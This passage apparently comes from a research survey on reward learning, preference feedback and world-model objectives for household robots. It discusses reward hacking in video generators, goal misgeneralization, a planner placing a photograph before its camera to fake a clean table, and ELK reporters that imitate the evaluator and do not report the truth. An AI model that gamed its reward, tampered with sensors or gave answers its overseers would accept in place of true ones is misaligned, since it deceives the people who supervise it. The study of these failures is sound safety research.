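KAIROS had won the previous year with hand-written scripts and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. GoUp's winning entry used a similar recipe, with about 26,000 labelled images of caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. In both contests, labels for what an image showed were more useful than labels that ranked behaviour. But the conditions didn't favour learning from preferences, because the organisers retrained each finalist's agents with at most four days on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback, spread over all four tasks.

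In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) also aimed to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, but they didn't let their agent, Dreamer 4, practise in the game. Instead, it practised inside a world model trained on 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' play. The recordings included the players' actions and a log of events, such as mining iron ore. The researchers turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward for completion, and specified the order in which the agent should attempt them. After practising inside the model, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, up from 17%.

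| | VPT | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Online video without actions | About 70,000 hours | None |
| Recordings with actions | 1,962 hours | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the actual game | About 1.3 million games | None |
| Source of the reward | Hand-set values for items | Logged events for 20 tasks |
| Games in which it found diamonds | Almost 20%, in 10 minutes | 0.7%, in 60 minutes |

The Dreamer 4 agent that found diamonds had action labels for all the video it was trained on. Hafner and colleagues separately tested how many action labels the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image quality, this gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from supplying all the actions. With 10 hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%.

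A small number of labels can therefore teach a video model what actions do. The test varied only the actions, so it doesn't show how few labels would teach the model what people want. Minecraft also logs its events automatically, whereas in a kitchen someone would have to mark when each plate was clean.

### Teaching the encoder what matters

A network that learns a reward from comparisons has to work out both what to look at and what to prefer. This takes many comparisons, and they are slow to collect. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, needed about a day to gather 200 rankings for one robot task. Their method, called RAPL, uses the rankings only to teach the image encoder which differences matter, an idea that *What Matters to You?* (2023) introduced. It works as follows:

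1. A person ranks three videos of a robot doing the task.
2. If the ranking is $i$, $j$, $k$ from best to worst, training adjusts the encoder so that $j$ ends up closer to $i$ than $k$ does.
3. To compute a reward, a program compares the frames of a new attempt with those of a video the person liked. The better they match, the higher the reward.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula with distances in place of rewards:

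$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two videos after the program has paired up their frames at the lowest total cost.

Like RAPL, a planner with a goal photograph measures distance between latent states, but no one has trained its encoder to treat the guest's cup as more important than the evening light. RAPL uses human feedback to train the encoder to make that distinction. It also compares whole videos, so a robot can lose reward for how it reaches the result.

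In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time, and a program did the ranking. RAPL's reward led to about 70% success with 150 rankings and about 45% with 25. An ordinary reward network trained on 150 rankings led to no more than about 10% success. It relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, and it did much worse than RAPL even with 300 rankings.

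Tian and colleagues then used a real arm whose policy could already do three tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. The user wanted it to pick up a cup by the handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edge, and place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines. The user gave 20 rankings per task. RAPL's reward then produced 200 artificial rankings, and the researchers trained the policy on those. The table shows how often the user approved of the result, over 15 arrangements of each task:

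| Training | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 rankings by a person | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Ordinary reward network, from 20 rankings | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward network, from 60 rankings | 70% | 40% | 40% |

RAPL did about as well on average as direct training on five times as many human rankings, though it was worse with the fork. A difference of ten points represents only one or two attempts. RAPL also reduced only the number of rankings needed, since the researchers had first collected 100 demonstrations of each task to train the policy.

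### Preference training of video generators

The largest collections of human comparisons about video come from companies and laboratories that want their generators to make better clips. These comparisons matter for robots because systems such as UniPi and DreamZero use generated video as a plan. Training a generator on them tends to shift its predictions toward what raters like. A robot's generator might then show a dropped plate landing safely because raters prefer that to seeing it break.

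Liu and colleagues used 12 video generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips, choosing separately for visual quality, motion quality, and match to the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then tested several ways of improving a generator with human preferences. The best method trained the generator directly on preferred and rejected clips, with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. When this penalty weakened at the noisiest stages of generation, the generator learned to exploit the reward and its videos developed visible faults. Keeping the penalty constant improved all three scores.

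None of the three scores is specifically for physical accuracy. A generator could please the annotators with a smooth, attractive clip in which wine pours upwards slightly, if nobody notices. There is good evidence that training for appeal can damage realism:

- In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), training on one popular reward model produced strange lighting and exaggerated highlights, and training on another produced dark, blurry structures. In 360 comparisons, viewers preferred the output of a different method 68% to 73% of the time, although its reward scores were slightly lower.
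- *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes an image generator that began adding people nobody had asked for, because its reward model favoured pictures with people in them. It also drifted towards a cartoon style.
- The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists physically implausible images and motionless clips among the results of pushing such rewards too far. A motionless clip at least contains no bad motion.

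This is still indirect evidence about physics. A proper test would measure a generator's physical accuracy before and after the same preference training.

Some researchers now target physical accuracy explicitly. In *SoliReward* (2025), people rate it separately. *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (2025) pairs a selected video with the most similar-looking of three generated ones and treats the generated one as worse, so that training concentrates on errors rather than style. *WorldPhy* (2026) trains a model to score the physical plausibility of robot videos made by world models. The scoring model agreed with people's preferences on 78% of 50 pairs. Its accuracy was only two points lower for generators absent from its training, but two points is one pair in a test of that size.

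#### Who appears in the video

Raters' choices also carry preferences that nobody asked about. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced these preferences through every stage of training. They examined two large collections of human choices between images and found that both favoured pictures of white people and neither was neutral about gender. Reward models trained on these choices amplified the imbalance. The researchers then used the reward models to train a video generator and gave it 42 prompts such as "a person is baking", with and without a stated ethnicity. The share of men and women shifted in the direction each reward model favoured, and the portrayals became more consistent from frame to frame. Three AI models identified gender and ethnicity in the videos, so their errors affect the measurements.

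The same process can also counteract a known bias. Cai and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison data to do this, which requires someone to look for the bias and decide what balance would be right.

### Whose approval, and of what?

The Bradley–Terry model merges everyone's choices into one reward. In the example with the stacked plates, 30 of 40 people chose two trips. The reward would be the same if all 40 mildly preferred two trips and chose them three times out of four, or if 30 strongly preferred two trips and the other 10, who in a home might be the people who own the plates, strongly preferred one.

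The raters are rarely a sample of the people affected. BASALT's judges had to have completed more than 10,000 paid online tasks and to pass a test on Minecraft, which was reasonable for a Minecraft contest. RAPL's robot did learn from the user it was meant to serve. Paid professionals compared the clips for Liu and colleagues, and a robot that plans with a generator trained on their choices would apply their preferences in other people's homes.

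Raters also judge only what they can see. The clips in that study last three to six seconds. A clip that short could show a robot putting a glass in a cupboard, but not that the glass was still dirty or that a guest came back for it. A rater could reasonably approve of the clip, and the reward model would then learn that the behaviour was good.

Even a rater who makes no mistakes can leave a reward model with the wrong preference. Suppose the robot moves slowly and spills nothing in every clip the owner likes, and moves fast and spills in all the others. A reward model can fit all of the owner's choices using speed alone. A robot trained on it could then earn a high reward while slowly pouring wine over the tablecloth.

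Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Reward models were more likely to learn the wrong thing when irrelevant features varied with approval, when people's choices were inconsistent, or when views of the scene were incomplete. Policies trained on such a reward tended to end up in situations unlike those in the comparisons, and in those new situations the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects the problem with goal misgeneralization. Its example is a game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. A reward model can make the same mistake about what a person liked, and every policy trained on it then has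 the wrong objective.

### When is a little feedback enough?

Twenty rankings were enough to change how a robot held a cup. The policy could already hold it both ways, only one user's preference mattered, and the difference was visible in every video. A little feedback is probably enough in similar cases, where it only has to select among behaviours the robot can already perform. Feedback helped BASALT's agents much less, which could barely build a house in any style. A reward also has to be more accurate when a policy is optimized harder against it, as Liang and colleagues note for robot judges.

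Teaching a system people's preferences about rare events takes either a great many labels or well-chosen ones. Suppose a robot reaches across a guest's plate in one attempt out of 200. A person who ranks 20 sets of three videos sees 60 attempts, and the chance that any of them includes the reach is about 26%. If none does, the rankings contain no information about whether the guest minds.

A world model can generate missing cases for people to label. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a system that generates imaginary behaviour chosen to be informative about what the user wants. The user labels this behaviour before the agent does anything, so a car crash, for example, can be labelled as bad without having to happen. In simulated tests, including a car-racing game, the method needed fewer questions than earlier methods and exposed exploitable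 errors in the reward before the agent could act on them.

The method has to balance realistic questions against informative ones, since the most informative futures may be ones that could never happen. It also needs a model that can generate both starting scenes and their consequences, which was hard for complex scenes in 2019 and is easier with current video generators. A model like V-JEPA 2, which predicts only latent states, would need a decoder to turn its predictions into images a person could label. Prediction errors can also lead to wrong labels. If the model wrongly shows the wine glass staying upright, the owner will approve a plan that knocks it over.

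## Does an objective keep its meaning when the situation or the world model changes?

Even if everyone labelled the robot's behaviour correctly, so that during practice the objective scored every outcome as the owner would, the objective could still fail later in two ways. The robot may face a situation that practice didn't include, where the goal it learned differs from the one people meant. Or its world model may keep learning until the numbers the objective takes as input represent something else.

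### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of the first problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward was correct.

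The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that only runs right will still hit the coin sometimes, so its success rate can overstate how well it has learned to seek the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

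Varying the coin's position during training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere at test time.

However, a few exceptions in training are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second game, and about 1% in a third.

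The same arithmetic applies to the dinner table. If a guest is still eating in one practice run out of 100, a policy that takes every plate can do everything right in the other 99. Its average score is then within 1% of the best possible, and training may never correct the last mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore choose practice situations by regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy in situation $\theta$:

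$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the average total reward. The plate-taking policy has no regret in an empty dining room and high regret when someone is eating, so training would return to that situation until the policy changed. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal even when only 1% of mazes were exceptions. In the game with the second 10% threshold, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations and a way to produce them, such as a world model.

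### Critics, policies and planners

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two learned parts, a policy and a critic that predicted future reward. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic gave high values near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the policy ran through it in all 114 cases, so the same correct reward had produced a different wrong goal in each part.

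LeCun's design has both a critic and a policy, so the two could fail in different ways there too. If the robot practised only in empty dining rooms, the critic might predict a low future cost whenever few plates remain, while the policy might take every plate within reach. Both mistakes could happen even with a correct reward, unlike the wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

A planner that scores each plan with a hand-written cost for missing the coin would still go for a coin in the middle of the level if its plans extended far enough to reach it. LeCun's planner relies on the critic for anything beyond the end of its plans, and the critic might lead it to the wall.

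The planner also needs a world model that predicts correctly in the new situation. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, tested this by giving planners new goals in familiar surroundings. In the original task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position. In Avoid-T it has to move around without touching the block, which should be easier. The table shows how often planners succeeded with world models trained only on Push-T. Stack-T is another new task, and it involves contact with the block:

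| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| DINO-WM, with a frozen image encoder | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| DriftWorld, which predicts pixels | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| A predictor given the true positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

The probable reason is that the recordings came from agents that were pursuing a goal. An agent far from the block nearly always moved towards it, so a model could predict the next frame well without using the action it was given. In symbols, it could learn

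$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the real effect of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agents took that action there. The result is a prediction of what usually happens next. A planner that asks what would happen if the agent moved away may get much the same answer as if it had asked about moving closer.

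Nam and colleagues tested this by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed less in situations where the recorded agents had mostly behaved in one way. The Sensorimotor World Model, which is trained so that the action can be recovered from two successive latent states, worked on Avoid-T but not on Stack-T. Even the predictor given the true positions did worse on Stack-T, so better perception alone would not solve the problem.

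Strictly speaking, this is a failure of competence, not goal misgeneralization, because the planner had the right goal but couldn't work out how to reach it. It matters here because human video also shows people pursuing goals. A model trained on kitchen footage may be good at predicting what happens when a hand reaches for a dirty plate, but bad at predicting what happens when the hand doesn't reach for it.

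Planners that set their own subgoals, as H-JEPA does, can also choose bad ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that goal misgeneralization becomes less likely if a separate part of the agent estimates whether each proposed target is reachable and rejects those that aren't. This would stop the robot from pursuing an impossible arrangement of plates, but not from clearing away a guest's unfinished dinner, because that target is reachable.

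### What the objective refers to

The owner wants the guest to be comfortable, but the objective takes latent numbers as input, and none of them is labeled "comfort". In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what the things people care about correspond to in the world, or in another model of it.

Wentworth starts from the idea that people care about things they can only infer. A host who wants guests to be comfortable would still care about a guest's discomfort even if the guest hid it perfectly. So the host's preference depends on the true value of a variable in the host's mental model of other people, not on the host's estimate of it.

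Suppose the robot asks the host to rank pictures of possible evenings, and the host puts those with frowning guests last. The robot could conclude that the host minds only visible frowns, and then prefer evenings when the guest is miserable in the next room. Asking the host to rank the robot's actions instead would help only if the host could predict their results. Some actions may not make sense within the host's understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have made sense to people before modern science.

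Wentworth points out that a system trying to help someone may predict poorly if it uses that person's model of the world, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may not be defined there. A few of those things, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not exist at all. He doesn't think the problem is always hopeless, though. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could find it useful, since studying one tree reveals something about others. Plates and cups are probably like trees in this way, but comfort is less clearly so because it looks different in different people.

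### A picture of a clean table

Suppose the robot's objective scores what the camera shows, and the robot places a large photograph of a clean table in front of the lens. The score is nearly perfect, but the plates are still on the table. To predict the camera image correctly, the world model must represent the photograph in some form, and perhaps the plates behind it. If people could extract that information, they could reject the plan.

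Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with a diamond in a vault, where a planner might tamper with the camera instead of stopping a thief. They propose adding a reporter, a network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

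| Situation | Correct answer to "Is the table clear?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates in plain view | No | No | No |
| Table clear, camera unobstructed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph in front of the lens | No | No | Yes |

The direct translator converts what the world model represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label only the first two kinds of case, neither reporter makes errors, so the translator scores no better in training than the simulator. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

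Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. If the evaluator judges correctly throughout training but would make mistakes in some other situation, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce a reporter that imitates the evaluator. They treat this case as goal misgeneralization, with "give the answer the evaluator would accept" replacing "go right". If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

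The first theorem shows only that training *may* fail, not how often. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it leaves open whether methods that examine the latent states would work. However, the proof assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so honest answers aren't guaranteed even when Wentworth's problem is set aside.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposed solution that compares two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. In the table example, one world would have a clean table and the other a photograph of one. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other difference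 between the worlds, such as the position of the robot's arm.

For a household robot, a second camera is a simpler precaution, and blocking both would take more planning than current arms do. Christiano and colleagues accept that extra sensors help but don't want to depend on them against systems that can make very complex plans. A more basic problem is that current world models may not contain the information at all. V-JEPA 2 scored only slightly above chance on the IntPhys 2 tests, in which objects pass out of view, so its latent state may hold little about plates behind a photograph, and even an honest reporter couldn't reveal information the model lacks.

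### When the model itself changes

So far the world model has stayed the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its model with a better one. If the goal refers to atoms and the new model has no atoms, the agent can't evaluate the goal until something translates it into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

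His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then apply the old goal:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

Here $U_{\text{old}}$ gives the value of each old state, and $\phi(s_0 \mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s_0$. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what actions will do and what the sensors will show.

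In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent should still go to the last square on the right. But the translation matched the new third square to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. If the agent's goal had been the old third square, the translated goal would give a value of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new third.

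The ends of the corridor are easy because the agent can observe them directly, whereas the middle squares all look alike. Preferences about comfort resemble a goal in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. A latent state with hundreds of thousands of numbers is far larger than the corridor model.

### A cost that no longer fits

A fixed cost can become wrong if the world model it is attached to keeps learning, even if nobody replaces the model. In this invented example, the latent state has two numbers. The first, $p$, is the number of plates left on the table, and the second, $q$, is how far the arm intrudes on a guest's space. Engineers have correctly set the cost to the first number plus twice the second.

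One plate is left, and a guest is still eating from it. The robot can wait, or it can reach across the guest and take the plate. It waits, because that costs 1 and reaching costs 6. Retraining then rotates the latent state by a quarter turn, so that a scene previously encoded as $(p, q)$ becomes $(-q, p)$:

| | Wait | Reach across the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent state | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Cost before retraining | 1 + 2×0 = 1 | 0 + 2×3 = 6 |
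| New latent state | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Same cost after retraining | 0 + 2×1 = 2 | −3 + 2×0 = −3 |

The robot now reaches across the guest. The cost formula is the same, but its first input now falls as the arm intrudes further, so greater intrusion lowers the cost.

The training loss does not keep an objective's meaning fixed, because it depends only on the distance between predicted and actual latent states. If the outputs of the encoder and the predictor rotate together, these distances stay the same, so engineers who monitored only prediction error would not notice the change.

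A sudden quarter turn is unlikely when training continues from the existing weights, but retraining from scratch could produce a rotation of any angle. Small rotations do less harm. In this example the robot chooses correctly until the angle passes 45 degrees, though choices between plans with more similar costs would change sooner.

Goal photographs work better than the cost when the encoder changes. If the planner encodes both the photograph and the predicted scene with the new encoder, a rotation of the latent space doesn't change the straight-line distance between them. A stored latent copy of the photograph, made with the old encoder, would fail just as the cost does.

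### Keeping the two together

The most direct solution is to freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did before they trained V-JEPA 2-AC on robot data. The cost function then always receives the same numbers for the same picture. But a frozen encoder can't learn new distinctions. If it gives a napkin on a plate and a napkin beside it the same latent state, a robot can never learn that a particular guest uses the napkin's position to signal that they have finished. Freezing the encoder also doesn't improve the predictor. DINO-WM had a frozen encoder and still did badly on Avoid-T.

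Engineers could instead update the cost whenever the encoder changes. In the two-number example, they could pass a few stored pictures through both encoders, work out the rotation and apply it to the cost. The new formula would be the second number minus twice the first, which again gives 1 for waiting and 6 for reaching. This simple version of de Blanc's translation works for a pure rotation, but retraining can also stretch the latent state or merge things the old encoder kept separate. If the new encoder no longer represents intrusion, no formula can recover it from the latent state.

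Retraining the cost function on people's original labels is more general, provided the labels are attached to stored pictures rather than old latent vectors. It removes the drift in the situations people labelled, but each retrained cost function may generalize differently to other situations. One version may treat an empty chair as a sign that the guest has left, and the next may not. Testing each version on labelled scenes kept out of training would catch some of these changes. This takes little work for plates, but for comfort it means asking people about many more evenings.

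If the cost function is tied to language, an instruction such as "don't crowd the guest" stays the same when the encoder changes, but the learned connection between the words and the latent state can still drift. That connection may also have been wrong from the start, as when GR00T N1.6 apparently treated "red" as a signal to move down. Language makes drift easier to detect, because people can ask the updated model to describe familiar scenes and check its answers.

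### Do different models learn the same concepts?

All these repairs would be easier if every good model ended up with much the same concepts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that as models improve, their internal representations will become more alike, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If so, a new encoder would still represent what the old cost function measured, and engineers would only have to find it.

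Some recent evidence supports the idea. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models trained on separate data share structure that reflects fine distinctions in human judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These sets of directions mostly matched across vision and language models after a rotation. Taking a word's direction from a text-only model, rotating it and adding it to a vision-language model's representation of one image region could make the vision-language model name a different object there.

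This result suggests that a single rotation can carry a concept from one model to another, which is encouraging for the repair in the two-number example. It also shows that two models can store the same concept in different directions, which is why the repair is necessary.

Other results suggest that the agreement is limited. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that more capable language models still match vision models better, as long as the captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. But they matched much less closely than two models of the same kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports an argument by Gröger and colleagues that part of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

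*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design rather than anything they learned about the world. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in how the models processed their input and was strongest on problems they failed to solve.

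The particular concepts an objective uses matter more to it than an average over many concepts. Training on kitchen video is likely to make a model represent plates, because plates affect what happens next in almost every clip. A guest's discomfort may change only a few frames, and two models could predict those frames about equally well even if one represents the discomfort and the other represents only the frown.
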